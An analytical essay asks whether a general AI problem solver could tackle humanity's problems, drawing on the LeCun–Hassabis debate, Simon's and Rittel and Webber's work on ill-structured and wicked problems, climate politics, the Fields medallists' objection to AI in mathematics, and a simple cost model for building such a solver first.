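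The general method has a 3/4 chance of success on either kind of hill but may need two holes, whereas a specialist on the right hill has the same chance with one. This is a small example of the trade-off between generality and power that Ernst and Newell found in GPS. A searcher who could learn from earlier hills in the same district would soon know which site to try first, and from then on would be at no disadvantage to the specialist.

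The theorem concerns an average over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible, though people often cite it as proof. If the problems we face had no pattern, experience would be useless and brains would waste energy. People do learn from experience, which is evidence that these problems have patterns.

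So broad ability is possible if the problems that arise share some structure. Hassabis thinks they do. He told Manyika that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have stable structures that evolved and survived over time, and that this suggests there should be patterns for a neural network to learn. That is a reasonable conjecture, and AlphaFold supports it for proteins. But the first premise also requires that some of what a system learns in one field, or at least its way of learning, be useful in other fields.

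### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 this became a public quarrel. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Two months later LeCun and three co-authors made his case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), arguing that the field should drop AGI as its aim.

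LeCun says that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking and seeing easy and chess hard. He said "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since any decent program beats him.

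All of that is true of chess, but generality is about how many things people can do, not how well they do them. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and is still a general practitioner. Goldfeder and colleagues also remark that writing a program to beat Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult, but the people who first worked out how to write such programs had the same limited memories as everyone else. Hassabis similarly replied that it is amazing people could invent chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747.

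LeCun's next argument, which is harder to answer, is that people feel general because they can't perceive the problems that are beyond them. He made the same argument in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, where he agreed that people are general with respect to everything they can imagine, which is a tiny part of everything possible. Arithmetic supports him. There are 2^(2^20) different rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts. That number is more than 300,000 digits long, and no brain could store more than a minute fraction of the rules.

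But almost all of those rules are patternless, like almost all the problems in the no-free-lunch theorem, and nobody needs to learn them. The argument would be stronger if many problems had a structure that mattered to people but that they couldn't grasp. That is inherently hard to rule out. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use and most people don't. But people worked out how bats do it and built sonar, so lacking a sense need not permanently limit what people can learn.

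Hassabis mainly replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, covers every computable environment, and Hassabis doesn't claim that people or AGI have it. He accepts the no-free-lunch theorem and agrees that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he claims that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither.

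Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem against the more ambitious definitions of AGI. They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This argument is separate from the theorem, which would hold even with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. If tasks share a structure, a system can learn it once, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several related tasks can improve performance. The argument also works poorly against Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers infinitely many environments but gives more weight to the simpler ones. An agent can score highly by doing well in those and neglecting nearly all the rest.

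A more modest meaning of "general" avoids much of this dispute. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence means breadth across many fields with real competence in each. They argued that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either. Chen told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", referring to large language models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. LeCun would say that this proves his point, because "general" now means "about as broad as a person". But people often use "general" to mean broad within limits, as in a general hospital, which treats many kinds of illness but only in humans.

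### Whether "in theory" is enough

Hassabis relies a good deal on a comparison with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and follows a fixed table of simple rules. Turing conjectured that such machines could carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hassabis told Manyika that the brain can be seen as a biological approximation of a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable. He says the same of today's large AI models.

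But very unintelligent things are approximate Turing machines too, including a cheap laptop and the computer that ran the General Problem Solver. Both can compute anything computable if they have enough memory and somebody supplies the right program. Learning has to find that program, which is the hard part.

In a sense, a laptop can even learn anything computable by brute force. It can generate every possible program in order of length, run them all a few steps at a time, and keep the shortest one that fits the data. With unlimited time and data, this method will eventually find a correct rule. But suppose the rule takes a program of just 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text. There are about 10^30 programs of that length, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to get through them, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

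So "could learn anything given enough time and data" is true even of a method that would never learn anything useful in practice. It can't support a claim about practical problem-solving, because a good learner differs from a hopeless one only in how much time and data it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis himself suspects that ordinary computers can't solve some problems in any practical amount of time.

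The Turing-machine argument does support a narrower claim, that brains and computers are probably not barred by their nature from learning whole subjects. Someone who thinks a machine could never learn biology, however long it had, needs to explain what part of biology no procedure can capture.

Hassabis has much better evidence in the historical record. Natural selection can't have prepared anybody for calculus or general relativity, since none of our ancestors survived by being good at them. Yet people with the same kind of brain learned both, along with plumbing and tax law, so human problem-solving ability has in practice transferred to tasks very different from those it evolved for.

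This evidence has limits as well. General relativity built on centuries of mathematics and physics that Einstein learned from books and teachers. No individual has mastered more than a few fields. Much of the generality that Hassabis admires belongs to societies, which record knowledge and divide work among specialists. An AI system could have that generality without the division of labour, because one model can be trained on the written record of every field.

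Recent AI systems provide a more direct test. Models from one family designed binders for scorpion toxins and carried out von Hippel's nine-loop calculation, and people use other models in that family to write software and report on an Ebola outbreak. Nobody built a separate system for each of these jobs. These results make the first premise look right for problems that people have written about at length. No theorem guarantees that the same ability will extend to very different problems, and "in theory" doesn't specify how long that would take.

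### Intelligence as the ability to learn

If good learners are those that need less time and data, it makes sense to include both in the definition of intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder and colleagues). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from those it had practised.

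AlphaZero plays chess far better than Carlsen, but it learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000. Carlsen became one of the best players in history with a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's practice, which counts in his favour by Chollet's measure. A full comparison would also have to account for everything a child knows before learning chess.

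Chollet's definition also requires anyone who uses it to state the scope of tasks, which the other definitions leave vague. He describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but a thing can be more or less general, just as it can be more or less heavy.

LeCun has since moved close to Chollet's position. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills don't count. He suggested that current language models aren't intelligent by that standard. People would often fail it too, because they usually solve new problems by adapting what they learned from old ones. The standard also fits the recent evidence poorly.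 Von Hippel had chosen a problem that was still open, so no one had trained Claude on a finished nine-loop calculation.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

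They arrived at this by requiring a good definition to be feasible, to be consistent (so that anything called general really is general), and to allow people to measure progress. They say Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. They call Hassabis's definition inconsistent, because it covers only what human minds can do and leaves out physical skills such as walking. They say OpenAI's can't be used to measure progress, because testers would have to add benchmarks for every new kind of work.

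| Aim | What the system must do | Over which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Earn reward, learning as it goes | Every computable environment, with simple ones counting most |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Outperform people | Most economically valuable work |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Match the human mind, including its discoveries | Everything the mind can do |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Surpass Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, working through a computer |
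| Intelligence (Chollet) | Learn efficiently | A stated scope |
| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Learn quickly and then exceed people | Everything people can do, and useful tasks beyond that |

SAI is more ambitious than the laboratories' definitions of AGI. A system that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do could learn to outperform them at most paid work, which would meet OpenAI's definition. It could also learn to make discoveries as great as Einstein's, as Hassabis requires. SAI's main advantage as a definition is that a system wouldn't have to know every trade at release, provided it could learn one quickly. But Hassabis also stresses the brain's potential to learn almost anything, so he and LeCun are closer on this point than their exchange of insults suggests.

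The proposal's third requirement also depends on utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet precisely defined and leave to other work. Without a definition, nobody can say which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify what they mean by speed. AlphaZero surpassed the best chess programs within hours, so it learned chess much faster than Carlsen by the clock but much more slowly by the number of games. Since a system may learn some skills quickly and others slowly, anyone who wants a single score for its adaptability has to decide how much each skill counts. Legg and Hutter ran into the same difficulty with their reference machine.

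The larger disagreement is about how to build such a system. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that LeCun thought large language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence. One reason, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, is that errors accumulate because these models produce text one piece at a time. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 steps comes out right 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. This holds if a single error ruins everything after it, but a system that checks its work can fix mistakes, and models now complete software projects and mathematical proofs that run to many thousands of steps.

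Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems with a world model, an internal simulation for predicting the results of actions and planning ahead. They expect fast adaptation to need several kinds of model working together, and they say that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. But their definition doesn't require any of this. A single model that learned to fold both better than people do, and could learn everything else as well, would meet the definition and would also be a general problem solver.

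## Which problems a solver can solve

A system could be general and still be of little use against poverty or war, if a lack of problem-solving ability isn't what keeps them going. The second premise is that the problems that matter are of a kind such ability can solve. Hassabis has been fairly specific about which kinds those are, at least for current techniques. In their conversation, Hassabis and Manyika discuss three conditions that his laboratory looks for:

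1. Someone can describe the problem as a search through a vast number of combinations, too many to check one by one. The game of Go, for instance, has about 10^170 possible positions.
2. There is enough data for a system to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
3. There is a clear objective, meaning a quantity to maximise or minimise. In a game it is the score. In a natural system it may be the free energy, which a protein lowers as it folds.

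Hassabis said that many problems fit this description. He looks among them for what he calls root-node problems. If all knowledge is a tree, solving a root-node problem opens whole new branches of research. He counts protein folding as one because of its value to drug discovery, and he also includes fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

DeepMind's successes are therefore weaker evidence for the second premise than they seem, because the laboratory chose problems that suited its methods. A surgeon who operates only on patients likely to recover will have an excellent record, but that record is little evidence of how other patients would fare. Calling something a root-node problem is also partly a forecast, since nobody can tell how much further work a solution makes possible until others have tried to build on it.

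Some AI can also work on problems that don't meet the three conditions. Claude writes reports on Ebola outbreaks, for example, although nobody has a formula for a good one. Developers train models on examples of good work and on people's ratings of the models' answers, using human judgement in place of the missing objective. This works well where competent people mostly agree about what is good, but where they disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement to use.

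### Ill-structured and wicked problems

A problem is well defined if someone can state in advance its starting point, the permitted moves and the test of success. Two papers published in 1973 observed that real-world problems are rarely well defined, but drew very different conclusions.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a co-author of the General Problem Solver (GPS), listed six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for solutions that a machine can apply. The solver must be able to represent every state, every move, and anything it might learn along the way. It also needs an accurate model of how actions affect the outside world, and the amount of computation must be feasible.

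Hardly any problem meets the criteria for being well structured. Even when proving a theorem in formal logic, a mathematician may succeed by borrowing an analogy from another proof, a resource nobody listed as permitted at the start. In chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but no one can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score instead and has to recalculate when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

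Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. An architect starts without a definite test of a good house. The possible materials run from wood and concrete to ice and camel hides, and new options keep turning up during the design. Drawings and models don't fully predict the finished building either. Frank Lloyd Wright's clients, for example, ended up with leaking roofs. But architects do design houses, and Simon thought their work has much in common with solving puzzles. He saw no real boundary between the two kinds of problem and no reason to think that AI would need a new kind of process for ill-structured ones.

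*The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) supports this claim in light of more than forty years of further research, though it adds that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. Recent AI also supports the claim. People give today's models vague requests for software, much as clients give architects vague requests for buildings, and often get something they can use.

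The other paper was *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Rittel and Webber, two Berkeley professors, one of design and one of city planning. They called the problems of science and engineering "tame" and those of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky, or vicious as in a vicious circle. They had watched the systems analysts, an earlier generation of general problem solvers, announce that they could take on anyone's problem and then lose confidence over two decades.

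They listed ten properties of wicked problems, the first being that no one can state definitively what the problem is. Poverty may mean low income, but low income may come from a weak economy, poor schools or bad health, and each diagnosis implies its own remedy. A wicked problem also has no point at which the work is finished, so planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience. Proposed solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people judge them differently according to their interests and values. The effects of a solution spread for decades, and a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away again.

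In one of Rittel and Webber's examples, a government given the objective of reducing crime could repeal some of the laws that define crimes, and the figures would fall at once. The optimisation models that analysts used needed a set of possible solutions, a list of constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber wrote that supplying these "is the wicked part of the problem" and probably matters more than the search that follows. Hassabis's third condition requires someone to have done that part already.

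An ill-structured problem lacks information or a good description, and a more intelligent solver can often supply both. Simon's architect, for example, can show his client a model of the house and ask whether she likes it. A wicked problem also lacks agreement about what would count as success, and a solver can't discover an agreement that doesn't exist. Planning a motorway is a wicked problem because it affects hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom want the road and some of whom live where it would be built.

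Rittel and Webber overstated the difficulty of social problems when they wrote that they are never solved. Their own paper begins by listing what planners and other professionals had achieved, including clean water, sewers, paved streets and the near-disappearance of the most dreaded diseases. They explained that these problems were relatively easy and that people had agreed on them. But then whether a problem is "wicked", as they called social problems, depends partly on how much people disagree about it, which can change.

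### Four cases

| Problem | What the solver searches | Data or simulator | Test of success | Agreement on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical conjecture | Possible proofs | Existing mathematics, plus software that checks proofs | Every step follows from the ones before | Almost complete |
| A protein's structure | About 10^300 possible shapes | About 150,000 known structures | The prediction matches laboratory measurements | Almost complete |
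| A cure for a disease | Possible drugs and other treatments | Plenty of data, but no simulator of a whole patient | Patients get better | Good for many diseases, poor for some |
| Climate change | Technologies, taxes, treaties and ways of living | Good for weather and materials, poor for politics | Warming stops, at a cost people accept | Good on the warming, poor on the cost |

General and specialised systems have had their greatest successes with conjectures and proteins. A disease is harder mainly because of the second condition. AlphaFold 2 predicted the static structure of a single protein. AlphaFold 3 predicts how biological molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell depends on cascades of interactions among many molecules at once. Hassabis hopes to simulate one pathway next, then a yeast cell, then part of a more complex organism and eventually a whole one. Researchers could then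 do most of their exploring on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster, and use the laboratory to confirm the results. He has wanted to do this for over twenty years, and simulating a human body would come much later than the first steps. Until someone can do that, the only full test of a drug is a trial in people.

It is usually clear whether a medical treatment has worked. If an antibiotic works, the bacteria are gone. Success is harder to judge for a cancer drug that gives patients four more months but makes them feel ill for three of them, and some deaf people object to the idea that deafness needs a cure. But most people with most diseases want to be rid of them, so medicine strongly supports the second premise.

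### Climate change

Several people in the industry have suggested that AI will solve climate change. Altman wrote in 2024 that "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the same year that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Hassabis hopes, more specifically, that AI will help by developing new materials and technologies faster, running existing infrastructure and electricity grids more efficiently, and modelling what is happening to the planet.

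Everything on Hassabis's list is technical, and much of it fits his conditions well. The search for a better battery material covers an enormous number of possible compounds, physicists can simulate many of their properties, and the objectives, such as storing more energy per kilogram, are easy to state. Controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor also fits, since engineers can simulate the plasma and know what shape they want it to hold. A working fusion power station is harder, because it also has to withstand its own radiation for years and sell electricity at a competitive price. Weather forecasting fits best, because there are decades of records to learn from and forecasts can be tested every day. Forecasting the climate of 2080 fits less well, because the only records come from one Earth and don't include a century like this one.

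The political parts of the problem are deciding who stops emitting and who pays. Suppose each of ten countries can make one cut in emissions at a cost to itself of 3. Because the atmosphere is shared, each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten make the cut, each gains 10 and pays 3, so each is better off by 7. But a country's own cut brings it only 1 of that gain, so whatever the others do, it saves 2 by not cutting. Without an agreement, nobody cuts, even if all ten governments understand this perfectly.

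Now suppose one of the countries is cold and loses little from warming, so each cut is worth only 0.2 to it. If everyone cuts, it gains 2 but pays 3, leaving it worse off by 1. The other nine together have a net gain of 63 and could easily compensate it. An AI could work out the payments instantly, but there are endless ways to divide the surplus of 62 that leave every country better off. Should the cold country get just over 1, an equal share, more because it is poor, or less because it burned more coal in the past? Countries have argued about these questions of fairness for over thirty years.

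Technology can still change the politics. If a new material lowers the cost of a cut from 3 to 0.5, nine of the ten countries will make the cut for their own benefit, without any agreement. Something like this has happened with solar power, whose cost fell by about nine-tenths in little more than a decade. Governments that had resisted emissions targets built solar farms because they were cheap. So Schmidt's bet has some merit, and a solver that could do only the technical parts might remove much of the political problem. Some of it would remain, because falling prices don't compensate coal miners or a country that lives on oil exports.

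Some technical solutions would also create political problems. Engineers could probably cool the planet fairly cheaply by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But someone would have to choose the temperature, and a country whose rains failed the next year would want to know who was responsible.

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (November 2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues argue that even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, there is little reason to think anyone will build it soon enough. They say the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Meanwhile, the race to build AGI is adding to emissions. They expect AI to account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand.

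That 3 per cent appears to be a share of electricity, and to cover data centres of all kinds. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double what they use now, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. This would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity but well under 1 per cent of all its energy, most of which still comes from burning fuel directly.

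In a 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, the agency estimated that data centres would cause less than 1.5 per cent of the energy sector's emissions over the following decade, although they were among the fastest-growing sources. It also estimated that if industries widely adopted existing AI applications, energy-related emissions could fall by about 5 per cent in 2035. That reduction would be several times larger than the data centres' own emissions, but far smaller than the cut needed. It would also depend on companies and governments adopting the applications, and people might offset some of it by using more energy.

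These figures weaken the charge that AI is a major cause of climate change, but they don't support the claim that AGI will solve it. Existing applications produce the 5 per cent, so it doesn't require AGI. The case for AGI depends on further discoveries, which the agency left out.

A rough calculation shows how the disagreement depends on the chance of success. Suppose the race to build AGI adds 1 per cent to emissions for ten years and, if it succeeds, AGI cuts emissions by a further 5 per cent for the next twenty. The race would add a tenth of one year's emissions, and success would save a whole year's. Pursuing AGI would therefore reduce expected emissions if the chance of success were above 10 per cent. Early cuts are worth more than late ones, which would raise that threshold, and a bigger breakthrough would lower it.

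Hattiangadi and colleagues think the chance is tiny and call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They argue that if anyone knew how to build it, they would have done so already. But engineers who know how to build a bridge still need several years to build it, so the argument fails as a general rule. "Baseless" is also too strong after a year in which general models solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their point about timing holds up better, because the world has to make most of the cuts with technology it already has or nearly has, whether or not AGI arrives in the 2030s.

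### Whether solving is the aim

Mathematics meets all of Hassabis's conditions, and it is where people have objected most strongly to what AI solves. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026). The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but adds that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

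Until recently, a solution to a famous mathematical problem was a good proxy for a new idea, because whoever solved it had almost certainly found one on the way. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook, and some of these ideas became tools that everyone uses. Supervisors also use problems to train students. If a machine produces the proof, people may get the answer without the idea or the training. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground", and they expect other professions to face the same difficulty.

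Terence Tao signed although he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before. By mid-September, more than 7,000 people had added their names.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, wrote in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he agreed with much of the letter but not with its ranking of aims. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others, including Gowers, want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He didn't want to tell mathematicians like himself that their temperament was wrong.

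Gowers's own experience supports both sides. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which he later understood far better than he would have if a teacher had told him about it. As an adult he led a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models now prove theorems without insights from that research, which has removed one of the main reasons for doing it, but he still thinks it is worth doing for the understanding it brings.

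Proofs and Prompts published two other replies together in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody mourns the lost skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for publishing results. He wrote that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being efficient at it. As a remedy, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given it for proofs.

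Nguyen's comparison works for longitude because sailors wanted to know where they were. Whether it works for mathematics depends on why someone wants the answer. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can use a proof that nobody understands, and a patient doesn't need to understand a cure. In these cases the declaration is not an objection to the second premise. It is an objection when the purpose was to do the solving, as with a student's exercises, or when the answer is only useful to someone who understands it.

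Hassabis's favourite problems are of that last kind. He went into AI because questions such as what time is and how gravity fits with the quantum world had preoccupied him since childhood, and he says he is driven by a desire to understand the world. A correct equation that no physicist could interpret would probably not satisfy that desire. AI might turn out to be good at explaining as well as proving, and then the medallists' fear would be partly misplaced. But companies would need to aim for explanations, and they have mostly advertised how many famous problems their models have solved.

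Hassabis also told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". He expected that for about the next decade, human experts would supply the hypotheses and AI would make testing them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. Simon had likewise noted that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into structuring it. If so, a machine that only answers questions does the easier part of the job, even in subjects where every answer is easy to check. Scientists can at least judge a question afterwards by whether it led to discoveries, but later results can't settle in the same way whether a society should aim for more wealth or more equality.

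### Completing a task and governing

In November 2026, a public dispute began over whether people should ever hand such decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same logic, they think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

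Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over", though Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

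Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he opposes letting AI govern. But he said that letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, is clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives. He also said society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security, and accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

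Amodei's distinction is a good one, and it roughly separates problems with an agreed goal from problems without one. The argument from self-driving cars works because nearly everyone wants to arrive safely, so we can use accident statistics to judge which driver is better. There is no equivalent measure of whether an AI is better at choosing a country's tax rates, because people disagree about what taxes are for.

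Sometimes there is no majority view for an AI to find. Suppose three equal groups of voters are choosing between a carbon tax, subsidies for clean power, and doing nothing.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tax | Subsidies | Nothing |
| B | Subsidies | Nothing | Tax |
| C | Nothing | Tax | Subsidies |

Two groups out of three prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to nothing, and two prefer nothing to the tax. Whatever an AI picks, a majority would rather have something else. It could look for a fourth option that everybody likes better, as good negotiators do. This may be where it would help most. If there isn't one, the voters need a procedure they all accept, even when they lose. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy makes sense here, since people can accept a decision because of how they reached it.

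Many tasks involve some governing. Whoever designs a cancer drug has to decide how much harm to accept for how much benefit. A fleet of self-driving cars needs a policy on how much to slow everyone down to save one more pedestrian. Rittel and Webber's examples of wicked problems include where to put a road and what to teach in schools, and an official could easily describe either as a task and give it to an AI. A government that delegated enough of these tasks would give up much of its power without ever having decided to.

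In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", with their judgement derived ultimately from human values. But human values conflict, and Rittel and Webber pointed out that no theory establishes which distribution of a society's wealth is best. Somebody would have to decide which values an AI should favour when it set people's incomes.

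## Why build the solver first, and what limits the gain

Nearly everyone would welcome a cure for pancreatic cancer, so we can look for one without first settling a dispute about values. But anyone with a billion pounds to spend on a cure could hire cancer researchers. The reason to spend it on AGI instead is the third premise, the leverage argument that if intelligence is the scarce input, the solver should come first.

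### The last invention

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, made the most extreme version of this leverage argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

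Good attached a condition that people often leave out, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) included this condition when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good still began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought someone would probably do so before 2000.

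Economists have a more modest version of the argument. In 1957 Zvi Griliches studied how hybrid corn had spread across the United States and called it the invention of a method of inventing, because it was a way to breed new varieties, each suited to its own district. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) and argued that deep learning could become a general method of invention and change how people do research in many fields. Griliches's example also shows a limit that Good ignored. Breeders had to repeat the crossing and field-testing for each district, and farmers in Alabama got good hybrids years after farmers in Iowa.

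A machine that can do a researcher's job would be especially valuable if progress takes ever more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the growth in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October that research productivity had fallen in most countries for half a century, while the number of researchers had grown rapidly. He expects AI to reverse this. Clark (2026) published the lecture in *Import AI 477* under a title announcing that the singularity had begun.

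In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of AIs. He predicted that they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

### The argument as a calculation

A small model with made-up numbers shows what the leverage argument depends on. It is only an illustration.

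Suppose there are *n* problems, and each would cost *c* to solve directly. A general solver costs *G* to build, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Thinking accounts for a share *s* of the cost of each problem, and the solver makes the thinking *k* times cheaper. Everything else, such as growing cells or pouring concrete, costs as much as before. Building the solver first pays, on average, when

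*p* · *n* · *c* · *s* · (1 − 1/*k*) > *G*

Let there be 100 problems costing 10 each, so that solving them all directly would cost 1,000, and let the solver cost 300.

| Problems the solver suits (*n*) | Share that is thinking (*s*) | Thinking becomes cheaper by (*k*) | Saving if the solver works | Chance of success needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 times | 900 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 times | 450 | 0.67 |
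| 100 | 0.5 | 100 times | 495 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10 times | 225 | Never pays |
| 20 | 1 | 10 times | 180 | Never pays |

The solver's ability, *k*, makes little difference to whether it is worth building first. If half of each problem consists of thinking, a solver that reduces the effort of thinking by a factor of 100 needs a 61 per cent chance of success, and one that reduces it by a factor of ten needs 67 per cent. The case for building AGI depends much more on the number of suitable problems, *n*, which is the subject of the second premise, and on the share of each problem that consists of thinking, *s*. Descriptions of AGI nevertheless focus on *k*, for example by comparing the system to a Nobel Prize winner.

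The model understates the case for AGI in at least two ways. It treats the attempt as all or nothing, whereas companies already sell unfinished solvers and people use them to solve problems. It also assumes that somebody could solve every problem directly at a known price. If the available researchers can't cure Alzheimer's disease at any price, the saving from a solver that could is enormous, and a single such problem might justify the whole cost. This is the strongest argument for building the solver first, but also the hardest to check, because nobody knows which problems are beyond the available researchers.

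In other ways the model overstates the case for building the solver first. It treats a cure in 2045 as being as good as one in 2035, and it leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Suppose half of each problem is thinking, *k* is 10, and the solver has an 80 per cent chance of working. The expected saving is 360, which leaves a net gain of 60 after building the solver. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that does 6,000 worth of damage would cancel that gain.

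### How a hundredfold speed-up shrinks

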